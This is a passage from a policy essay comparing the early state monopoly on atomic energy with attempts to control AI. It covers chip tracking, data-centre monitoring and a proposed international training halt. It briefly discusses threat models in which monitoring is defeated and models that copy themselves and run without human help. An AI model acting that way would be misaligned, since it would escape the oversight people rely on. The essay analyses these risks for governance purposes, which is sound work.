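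The orders also seem to have kept the technology out of public view. New words from the titles of secret patents did not become noticeably more common in books and other patents until 1945. But Gross could not measure what Germany or Japan would have done with the information.

### Did the Navy choose the world's reactors?

Government money can also commit an industry to a design before anyone has properly tested the alternatives. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to slow neutrons and carry away heat. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that they dominate largely because the US Navy adopted them early and developed them heavily, although many people considered other designs better.

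Admiral Hyman Rickover needed a small, powerful reactor for submarines, and a light-water design met that need. Westinghouse, which built the first submarine reactor, then supplied a similar one for a power station near Pittsburgh. By then the manufacturers knew how to build this type, and the government already had plants to produce the enriched uranium it used. In Britain and France, which had much less enrichment capacity, early power reactors used natural uranium and gas cooling. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* says that gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate.

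An early order can decide which design an industry adopts. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first reactor of type A costs 100, the first of type B costs 90, and each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 10 percent. If the Navy buys eight of type A, the eighth costs 100 × 0.9³, or about 73, and a utility will then choose A over an untried B at 90. But if the Navy had bought eight of type B, the eighth would have cost about 66. Everyone may therefore end up with the more expensive design even though each buyer made a sensible choice.

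Defenders of light water say it won on merit. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* cites a survey in which 24 American utilities said nuclear power had saved their customers more than $750 million in 1974. The survey compared nuclear power with fossil fuels shortly after a sharp rise in oil prices, so it gives little evidence about other kinds of reactor. *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* reports that utility executives later rejected radical departures from light water because they wanted proven technology. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Cowan's theory also predicts that buyers will prefer whatever has been built most often.

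Britain's experience is better evidence that light water won on merit. Its state-owned electricity industry chose an advanced gas-cooled design in 1965, but the first station it ordered did not supply electricity until 1983, and Britain later bought a light-water reactor. But Canada's heavy-water reactors have worked well for decades. The US Navy probably explains why light water got ahead so quickly, but it is much less certain that the world would have had better reactors without the Navy's involvement.

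### What the monopoly may have prevented

If private companies had been free to own plutonium from 1946, more sites would have held bomb material, and the government would have had to guard or inspect all of them. Some companies might have sold material or equipment abroad. This concern was reasonable, since in 1965 the Commission found that a private fuel company in Apollo, Pennsylvania, could not account for roughly 200 pounds of highly enriched uranium. Investigators suspected someone had sent it to Israel but never proved it, and some of the missing uranium may have been stuck in equipment or lost in waste. Government plants also had unexplained losses.

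State ownership did not prevent accidents. In 1957 a fire at Windscale, in a British government reactor that made plutonium for bombs, spread radioactive material over nearby farms.

The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) credits the 1954 Act with letting American companies develop nuclear technology safely under a single federal regulator. This argument supports central licensing, and it supports ending the state monopoly at least as much as creating one.

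The harms of secrecy are easier to count than its benefits because they more often leave records. A delayed patent has a filing date, and a missing product leaves a gap in a catalogue. But nobody records the plutonium thefts that never happened because no private company had any plutonium to steal. Some harms also go unrecorded, such as a reactor design that an engineer never attempted, but the published figures still tend to make early control look worse than it was.

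### What a fair comparison would need

Without the government monopoly, the country would probably have had licensed private reactors a few years earlier, since hardly anyone in 1946 wanted an open market in plutonium. It may have lost very little electricity as a result of the monopoly, because only a few utilities came forward when Congress allowed private reactors. But secrecy had left the utilities with little experience, which may be why so few came forward, so the loss could have been larger.

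The effects of ownership, secrecy and government spending should also be considered separately. The Navy could have favoured light water without a monopoly. The Patent Office kept inventions secret without owning them, so Gross's results can't simply be applied to atomic energy. Losses to individual firms can overstate the loss to the country. Gross found that the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, although he could not reliably tell how fast they would have grown without the orders.

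Averted harm is the hardest part to measure. Suppose the monopoly cost $1 billion and a stolen bomb would have done $100 billion of damage. The monopoly would have been worth its cost if it reduced the chance of a theft by one percentage point. No historian could detect so small a change from one country's record, and there is no close comparison, because Britain, France, Canada and the Soviet Union also began their atomic programmes under state control.

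## Could governments have controlled AI early, and what can they still control?

Governments paid for much of the early research on AI, but none took control of the technology before companies depended on it. In the 1980s governments had the money and access to most of the experts, but few people saw a danger. By the time many people did, private firms employed the experts and had millions of customers.

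### The 1980s: Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason from stored facts and rules. The following year DARPA, the military agency behind the ARPANET, started its Strategic Computing programme and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. DARPA wanted a vehicle that could drive itself and software to help fighter pilots and naval commanders.

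Three of the seven conditions for early control held fairly well in the United States. DARPA had been the main funder of academic AI research since the 1960s, and most of the leading experts worked at a few universities. Companies sold expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, but few customers relied on them. The market for the special computers that ran these programs collapsed in 1987, with little effect on the rest of the economy.

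The other four conditions were not met. Researchers had published openly since the 1950s, and the Japanese project gave its software away when it ended. There was no chokepoint, because AI programs could run on ordinary computers. American officials worried about losing to Japan, whose chip makers were already beating American ones, and hardly anyone thought AI itself was dangerous.

A government that wanted to control AI would also have restricted the wrong technology. Both programmes relied mainly on hand-written rules and logic. The AI systems of 2026 descend from neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a good way to train such networks in a *Nature* paper that anyone could read. Officials trying to control expert systems would probably have ignored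 it. In the decision model, the chance that control works would have been close to zero even if every researcher had obeyed.

### 2012–2017: open papers and private laboratories

In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto won a contest for software that recognises objects in photographs. They had trained their neural network in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games, and they published the method. Google hired all three the next year by buying their tiny company, and in 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London laboratory. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the design behind most later language models.

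Companies let their researchers publish partly because good researchers could choose where to work and wanted credit for their discoveries, as Fermi and Joliot-Curie had wanted in 1939. Expertise was still concentrated, but in firms that could pay far more than a government laboratory. Google, Facebook and Baidu already had huge businesses in search and advertising before there was much of an AI industry, and they used neural networks to improve them.

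Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025) that AI was basically the first revolutionary technology in about a century that the Defense Department had not funded. As a result, he argued, the department understood AI less well than earlier technologies and had less power to shape it. Buchanan exaggerates the contrast, since AT&T paid for the transistor and DARPA paid for much of the AI research of earlier decades. But he is right that the breakthroughs after 2012 came mostly from companies and that the government had little say in them.

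Nvidia designed most of the graphics cards that researchers used, and a few factories in Asia made them. Restricting the cards would have restricted what gamers could buy, at a time when AI was a small part of the market. Some scientists and writers warned that AI could become catastrophically dangerous, but other experts thought this was science fiction. The United States had a clear lead, although in July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

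American officials also had no suitable law. Neither the born-secret doctrine nor the Invention Secrecy Act covered published AI research, and courts had begun to treat source code as speech. To control that research, Congress would have had to restrict the publication of mathematics because of a forecast that many experts rejected.

### Late 2026

Leading AI companies now keep many of their methods secret. Other companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns during training, so anyone with suitable computers can run them. Buchanan worries about spies stealing the secret models and about engineers discussing their techniques at San Francisco house parties.

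The table shows how each condition changed.

| Condition | 1980s | 2012–2017 | Late 2026 | When it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Open research | Open papers and code | Mixed | Before the 1980s |
| Concentrated expertise | A few universities | A few firms | A few firms at the frontier | Around 2013, when firms hired the experts |
| No incumbents | Mostly held | Large internet firms | Large AI and internet firms | By 2012 |
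| Physical chokepoint | None | Chips shared with gamers | Specialised chips | Failed at first, but now fairly strong |
| State as main funder | Held in the United States | Failed | Failed | By 2012 |
| Shared belief in the danger | Absent | A minority | Common but disputed | Has never fully held |
| No close rival state | Japan was close | Held for the United States | China is close | In the 1980s, and again by 2026 |

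In 1945, most of the conditions held at once for atomic energy. For AI they came in the wrong order, so a government probably could not have controlled the whole field at any of these dates.

Governments may have had their best opportunity to control AI between about 2018 and 2022. Training the largest models had begun to require thousands of specialised chips, but few people outside the technology industry used the models. A government could have required companies to report large chip purchases without taking anything away from the public. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but that rule was meant to hold back a rival and did not limit what American companies could build.

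### Did officials plan to confine AI to a few companies?

The investor Marc Andreessen says the Biden administration planned to close the AI industry to new companies. He and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, met senior White House staff in May 2024. In a recording played on The Ezra Klein Show, Andreessen says the staff told them there would be no AI startups, only "two or three large companies" under direct government control. He gave Joe Rogan a similar account. In the excerpt transcribed in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, he calls the plan "full government control" and says officials told him not to bother starting new companies.

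Andreessen also says that an official cited the secrecy of Cold War physics and was prepared to treat the mathematics of AI the same way. *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026) gives Horowitz's version, in which he objected that restricting AI models would mean outlawing mathematics, and the official replied that the government could do that, as it had with nuclear physics in the 1940s. In this version, the official claimed the power without announcing a plan to use it. Horowitz also suggested that classification might have slowed progress in fundamental physics, though he admitted he didn't know what the government had classified. The claim about physics is exaggerated.

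Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said of the story "I don't think it's true", according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said that OpenAI and other companies had met the administration, but that nobody had proposed letting only a few companies build AI. He also doubted that the administration was competent enough to organise such a scheme. Altman was not describing the same meeting, and OpenAI would have been one of the obvious beneficiaries, so his denial is weak evidence against the story.

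Buchanan told Klein that he had met Andreessen once and they had talked about startups and competition. Asked whether Andreessen's account matched that conversation, he did not answer directly and pointed to the administration's record. Its 2023 order on AI had a long section on competition, and its purchasing rules called for agencies to use a variety of suppliers. In about July 2024, two months after the meeting Andreessen describes, the administration published a report that found no evidence yet for restricting models with public weights. An administration determined to abolish AI startups would probably not have published that report. But Andreessen says officials were describing plans for a second Biden term, and the record of the first term cannot rule out such plans.

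Andreessen had reasons to present the meeting in the worst light, though they don't make his account false. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* notes that his firm had invested in several AI startups and that he had published a manifesto against AI regulation in 2023. He cited the meetings as a reason for endorsing Donald Trump. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, one of his best-known interviews on the subject, discloses that he and his wife were early investors in the publication.

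Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes someone from the firm listing the White House chief of staff, the national security adviser and the commerce secretary among the officials they met. But neither Andreessen nor Horowitz says in these interviews which official made the reported remarks. The account is therefore still one participant's claim, supported by his business partner.

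The two men may have mistaken a prediction for a plan. Klein says people worried about AI safety had told him that governments would eventually need to regulate the most powerful models and stop their weights from circulating freely. Buchanan thinks the cost of building such models pushes the industry towards a few large companies anyway. An official who said both things could have sounded as if the government intended to choose which companies would succeed.

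### Chips, data centres and contracts

Governments have more control over the physical side of AI than over its ideas. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a supply chain in which a few factories make virtually all the best AI chips. Those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and for the machines that print the finest circuits. Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be much easier than finding those already sold. He also thinks a simpler way to make chips is unlikely to emerge soon, because new manufacturing processes have usually taken decades to mature.

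Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which are hard to hide. Inspectors can look for them in satellite images, electricity records and the paperwork for chip sales. Companies also need permits and a great deal of electricity to build them. Buchanan says electricity was the closest thing to a specific request the AI laboratories made. A government could attach conditions to the permits and the electricity supply. In its last days the Biden administration instead tried to speed up construction, partly because it feared companies would otherwise build in Middle Eastern states with plenty of energy.

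Klein observed that AI companies want export controls and chip makers do not. Buchanan defended the controls by noting that Nvidia's share price had risen about tenfold since they began in 2022. Nvidia might have earned even more with access to the whole Chinese market, and Buchanan conceded the general point. Still, it is easier for a government to restrict a technology when some of the largest incumbents support the restriction.

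The comparison with uranium is useful but incomplete. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling AI through chips, acknowledge that chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and that a finished model, unlike plutonium, can be copied by anyone.

Controlling a large share of the world's AI chips may give governments false confidence, as controlling 97 percent of uranium production did for General Groves. In a hypothetical world with 10 million AI chips, governments that could track 95 percent of them would miss 500,000, enough for five secret training runs of 100,000 chips each.

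The third lever, government purchasing, is weaker. Agencies can refuse to buy a model they consider unsafe, but the largest AI companies have many other customers, as chip companies did by 1980.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett asks whether governments could still stop the development of more powerful AI if they decided they had to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt, and he analyses a scheme his colleagues had proposed.

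Under that scheme, governments would ban training any model with more than a set amount of computing. They would move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track every new chip and check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. They would also restrict research into more efficient training, since it would let people build the same model with fewer chips. Each country would have to let others verify that it was following these rules. People could keep using existing models.

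Barnett identifies fifteen developments that could make the scheme impractical or impossible, in four groups.

| Group | Development | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | They cannot find existing chips | With difficulty |
| | They cannot track new chips | With difficulty |
| | Cheats defeat the monitoring | Yes |
| Limits on training | Companies train models across many small sites | With difficulty |
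| | Training becomes more efficient | Almost impossible |
| | A new method needs far less computing, or models gain ability by running longer | Almost impossible |
| | Restrictions on research fail | With difficulty |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one | Almost impossible |
| | Someone releases one | Almost impossible |
| | Someone releases one that can run and spread without people | Almost impossible |
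| Politics | Society depends on AI, or the public wants more of it | With difficulty |
| | AI companies gain influence | Yes |
| | States refuse inspection | Yes |
| | Nobody will enforce the rules | Yes |
| | More countries build AI, or the great powers fall out | With difficulty |

More efficient training is the clearest example of a change that governments could not undo. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, a company could train an equivalent in the same time with about 400 chips after five years at the slow rate, or about 28 chips after two years at the fast rate. The range matters because inspectors might find 400 chips but would have little hope of finding 28.

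Barnett thinks it is much easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to control one that already exists. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few can run the trained model. The weights of the largest public models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive, and training normally leaves many copies on different machines. Even an honest company could not prove to a rival country that it had deleted them all. In his analysis, eight of the other fourteen developments could lead directly to someone training such a model.

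His definition of a dangerous model is very broad. It covers any model that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build such a model, or be modified to do either. This caution makes sense if one mistake could be fatal. But on a strict reading, some existing models might already qualify, and governments would then have lost the easiest version of the option.

The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he may be too optimistic about politics. He counts the influence of AI companies as reversible. Governments have reversed such influence before, but Britain had to buy out its telegraph companies at great expense, and the United States relaxed its limits on encryption once many businesses depended on it. His judgement about inspection is better supported, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties, even though they had earlier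 failed to agree on the Baruch Plan.

### Should governments prepare now?

Barnett admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do, so he wants governments to prepare before they know whether they will need to. They could require new chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing instead of buying chips, and make companies report what their models can do. They could also keep chipmaking machines out of countries unlikely to accept inspection. Barnett thinks these steps would cost relatively little and points out that they would not halt AI.

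Adam Thierer makes the opposite case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. He argues that people find out which technologies and businesses work by letting them compete. If the government owned part of the AI industry, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which uses were socially desirable. He thinks broad taxes and general regulations can address the risks and benefits of AI.

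Barnett and Thierer disagree less about the immediate steps than their papers' titles suggest. Barnett does not propose public ownership, and Thierer's argument against it has little bearing on a rule that chips must report their location. They would disagree sharply over the halt that Barnett wants to keep possible, which might involve interviewing researchers about their work and banning some kinds of research.

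A version of the earlier decision model helps show what the dispute is about. Suppose preparation costs 2 and raises the chance that a later restriction works from 20 to 60 percent, and that a successful restriction prevents a loss of 100. If p is the chance that the technology is harmful, preparing is worthwhile when p × 0.4 × 100 is greater than 2, which means p is above 5 percent.

Thierer might answer that a government with the means to restrict AI will be tempted to use them even if AI is harmless. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it would restrict harmless AI, and that society would then lose benefits worth 200. Preparation is then worthwhile only if 40p is greater than 2 + (1 − p) × 0.1 × 200, which requires p to be above about 37 percent. The numbers are invented, but much of the disagreement is about the risk of needless restriction. Someone who trusts governments not to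 restrict AI needlessly can support preparation even if a catastrophe seems unlikely.

Thierer's worry has some basis. The British Post Office, for example, controlled broadcasting under a law Parliament passed before broadcasting existed. But doing nothing can also lead to heavy-handed control. If a government discovers a serious danger and has no record of who owns the chips, it may have to search far more people or shut down far more data centres. Barnett's reporting requirements and chip tracking therefore seem worth having, provided the law limits what officials may do with the information. His case for restricting research before anyone has shown a danger is weaker, because the restrictions would do harm even if governments never halted AI.

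### How useful is the nuclear comparison?

Many of these proposals borrow from nuclear history. The 43 studies Hatz reviewed use it in four areas: the early development of a powerful technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. She found the studies on domestic safety rules quite optimistic, because countries have workable systems for licensing reactors, investigating accidents and deciding who pays for damage. An AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency gets much more criticism, because the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and software changes faster and is harder to inspect than nuclear material.

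Hatz concludes that nuclear history can be useful even where AI is different, because it gives people terms for describing competition between states, helps them avoid plans that have already failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, one group of researchers adapted the idea of mutually assured destruction to AI, suggesting that states might hold back from seeking dominance if they could sabotage each other's AI systems.

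This is a fair defence of historical comparison, but her method makes a favourable result more likely. She included only studies that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, and people who thought the comparison useless had little reason to write one. Her review shows how researchers use the comparison, but it cannot show whether the policies they recommend would work.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, is more worried about how comparing AI to the Manhattan Project influences officials. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI before China did, and in 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons argues that such comparisons are misdirecting policy, and that the government needs time to deal with the many possible threats from advanced AI.

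She does find one nuclear comparison helpful. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly personal decision to release a powerful model. But a missile does its damage directly, whereas a released model does harm later, through the many people who may misuse it. This difference supports Barnett's emphasis on what happens before release, because a government can negotiate with the few companies that train the largest models but not with everyone who downloads one.

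A more basic problem with using the Manhattan Project as a model is that in 1945 the American government already controlled almost everything it needed for atomic energy. To reach the same position with AI, the government would have to take over companies that already have customers, investors and data centres.

### What the United States did in 2026

The American government used or considered several kinds of pressure on AI companies in 2026. Some would amount to soft nationalization, which usually means that the state gradually increases its control over private firms without taking ownership. Thierer uses the term more broadly to include government shareholdings and profit-sharing.

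The most forceful attempt at control concerned Anthropic, which sells its Claude models to businesses and government agencies but would not let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February the defence secretary threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies give priority to government orders. The Biden administration had used the same law in 2023 to make developers of the largest models share the results of safety tests. Buchanan says some company heads thought complying had taken one employee a day.

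The government had threatened to compel Anthropic, but on 27 February President Trump instead told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, in a post quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026). Both steps concerned the terms on which the state could use an existing product, and neither stopped Anthropic from building more powerful models.

In the spring Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos, was too dangerous to release to the public immediately, and the Trump administration met AI companies to discuss the risk to computer security. According to Encode, the White House was considering an order that would, among other things, require the government to test and approve models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared this to approving a drug. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* points out that Trump's officials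 had once mocked the idea of government review before release.

Compulsory approval would be much stronger than the testing that already existed. The Biden administration had set up an AI Safety Institute to examine models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The institute had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, but companies took part voluntarily. Officials can learn about a danger from voluntary testing before the public has access to the model, but a company that disagrees with them can release it anyway.

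By June senior officials had also held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about the government taking shares or part of their profits, according to reports that Thierer cites. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of each large AI company, which would be close to ordinary nationalization. A small shareholding might give the government very little control, but it would still give the government a financial reason to want the companies to grow, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had reasons to promote the industry it regulated.

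In September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic's and OpenAI's consultations with officials about weaknesses in cryptography are also voluntary, like the physicists' self-censorship in 1940.

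| Measure | Status in 2026 | Control of an existing industry, or early enough to pre-empt one? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act against Anthropic | Threatened | Existing industry |
| End of federal use of Anthropic's products | Ordered | Existing industry |
| Government shares or profit-sharing | Discussed | Existing industry |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Existing industry |
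| Testing before release | Voluntary; compulsory approval considered | Existing industry, but could stop a new ability before customers depend on it |
| Consultation on cryptographic weaknesses | Under way, voluntary | Could delay the spread of one ability |
| Limits on chip exports | In force since 2022 | Existing chip industry, but could slow new AI industries abroad |

Governments can no longer control AI as a whole pre-emptively, because so many firms already depend on it, but they can still control particular abilities and products this way. No large market yet depends on models that can copy themselves to new computers and keep running without human help, so a government could forbid their release without taking anything away from ordinary users. Governments could also set a rule, before the next generation of AI chips goes on sale, that the chips must report their location.

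AI that does AI research is a harder case. It has few outside customers, but the largest companies are already competing to build it and expect it to speed up all their other work. A government that waits until they rely on it will again be regulating an existing industry.
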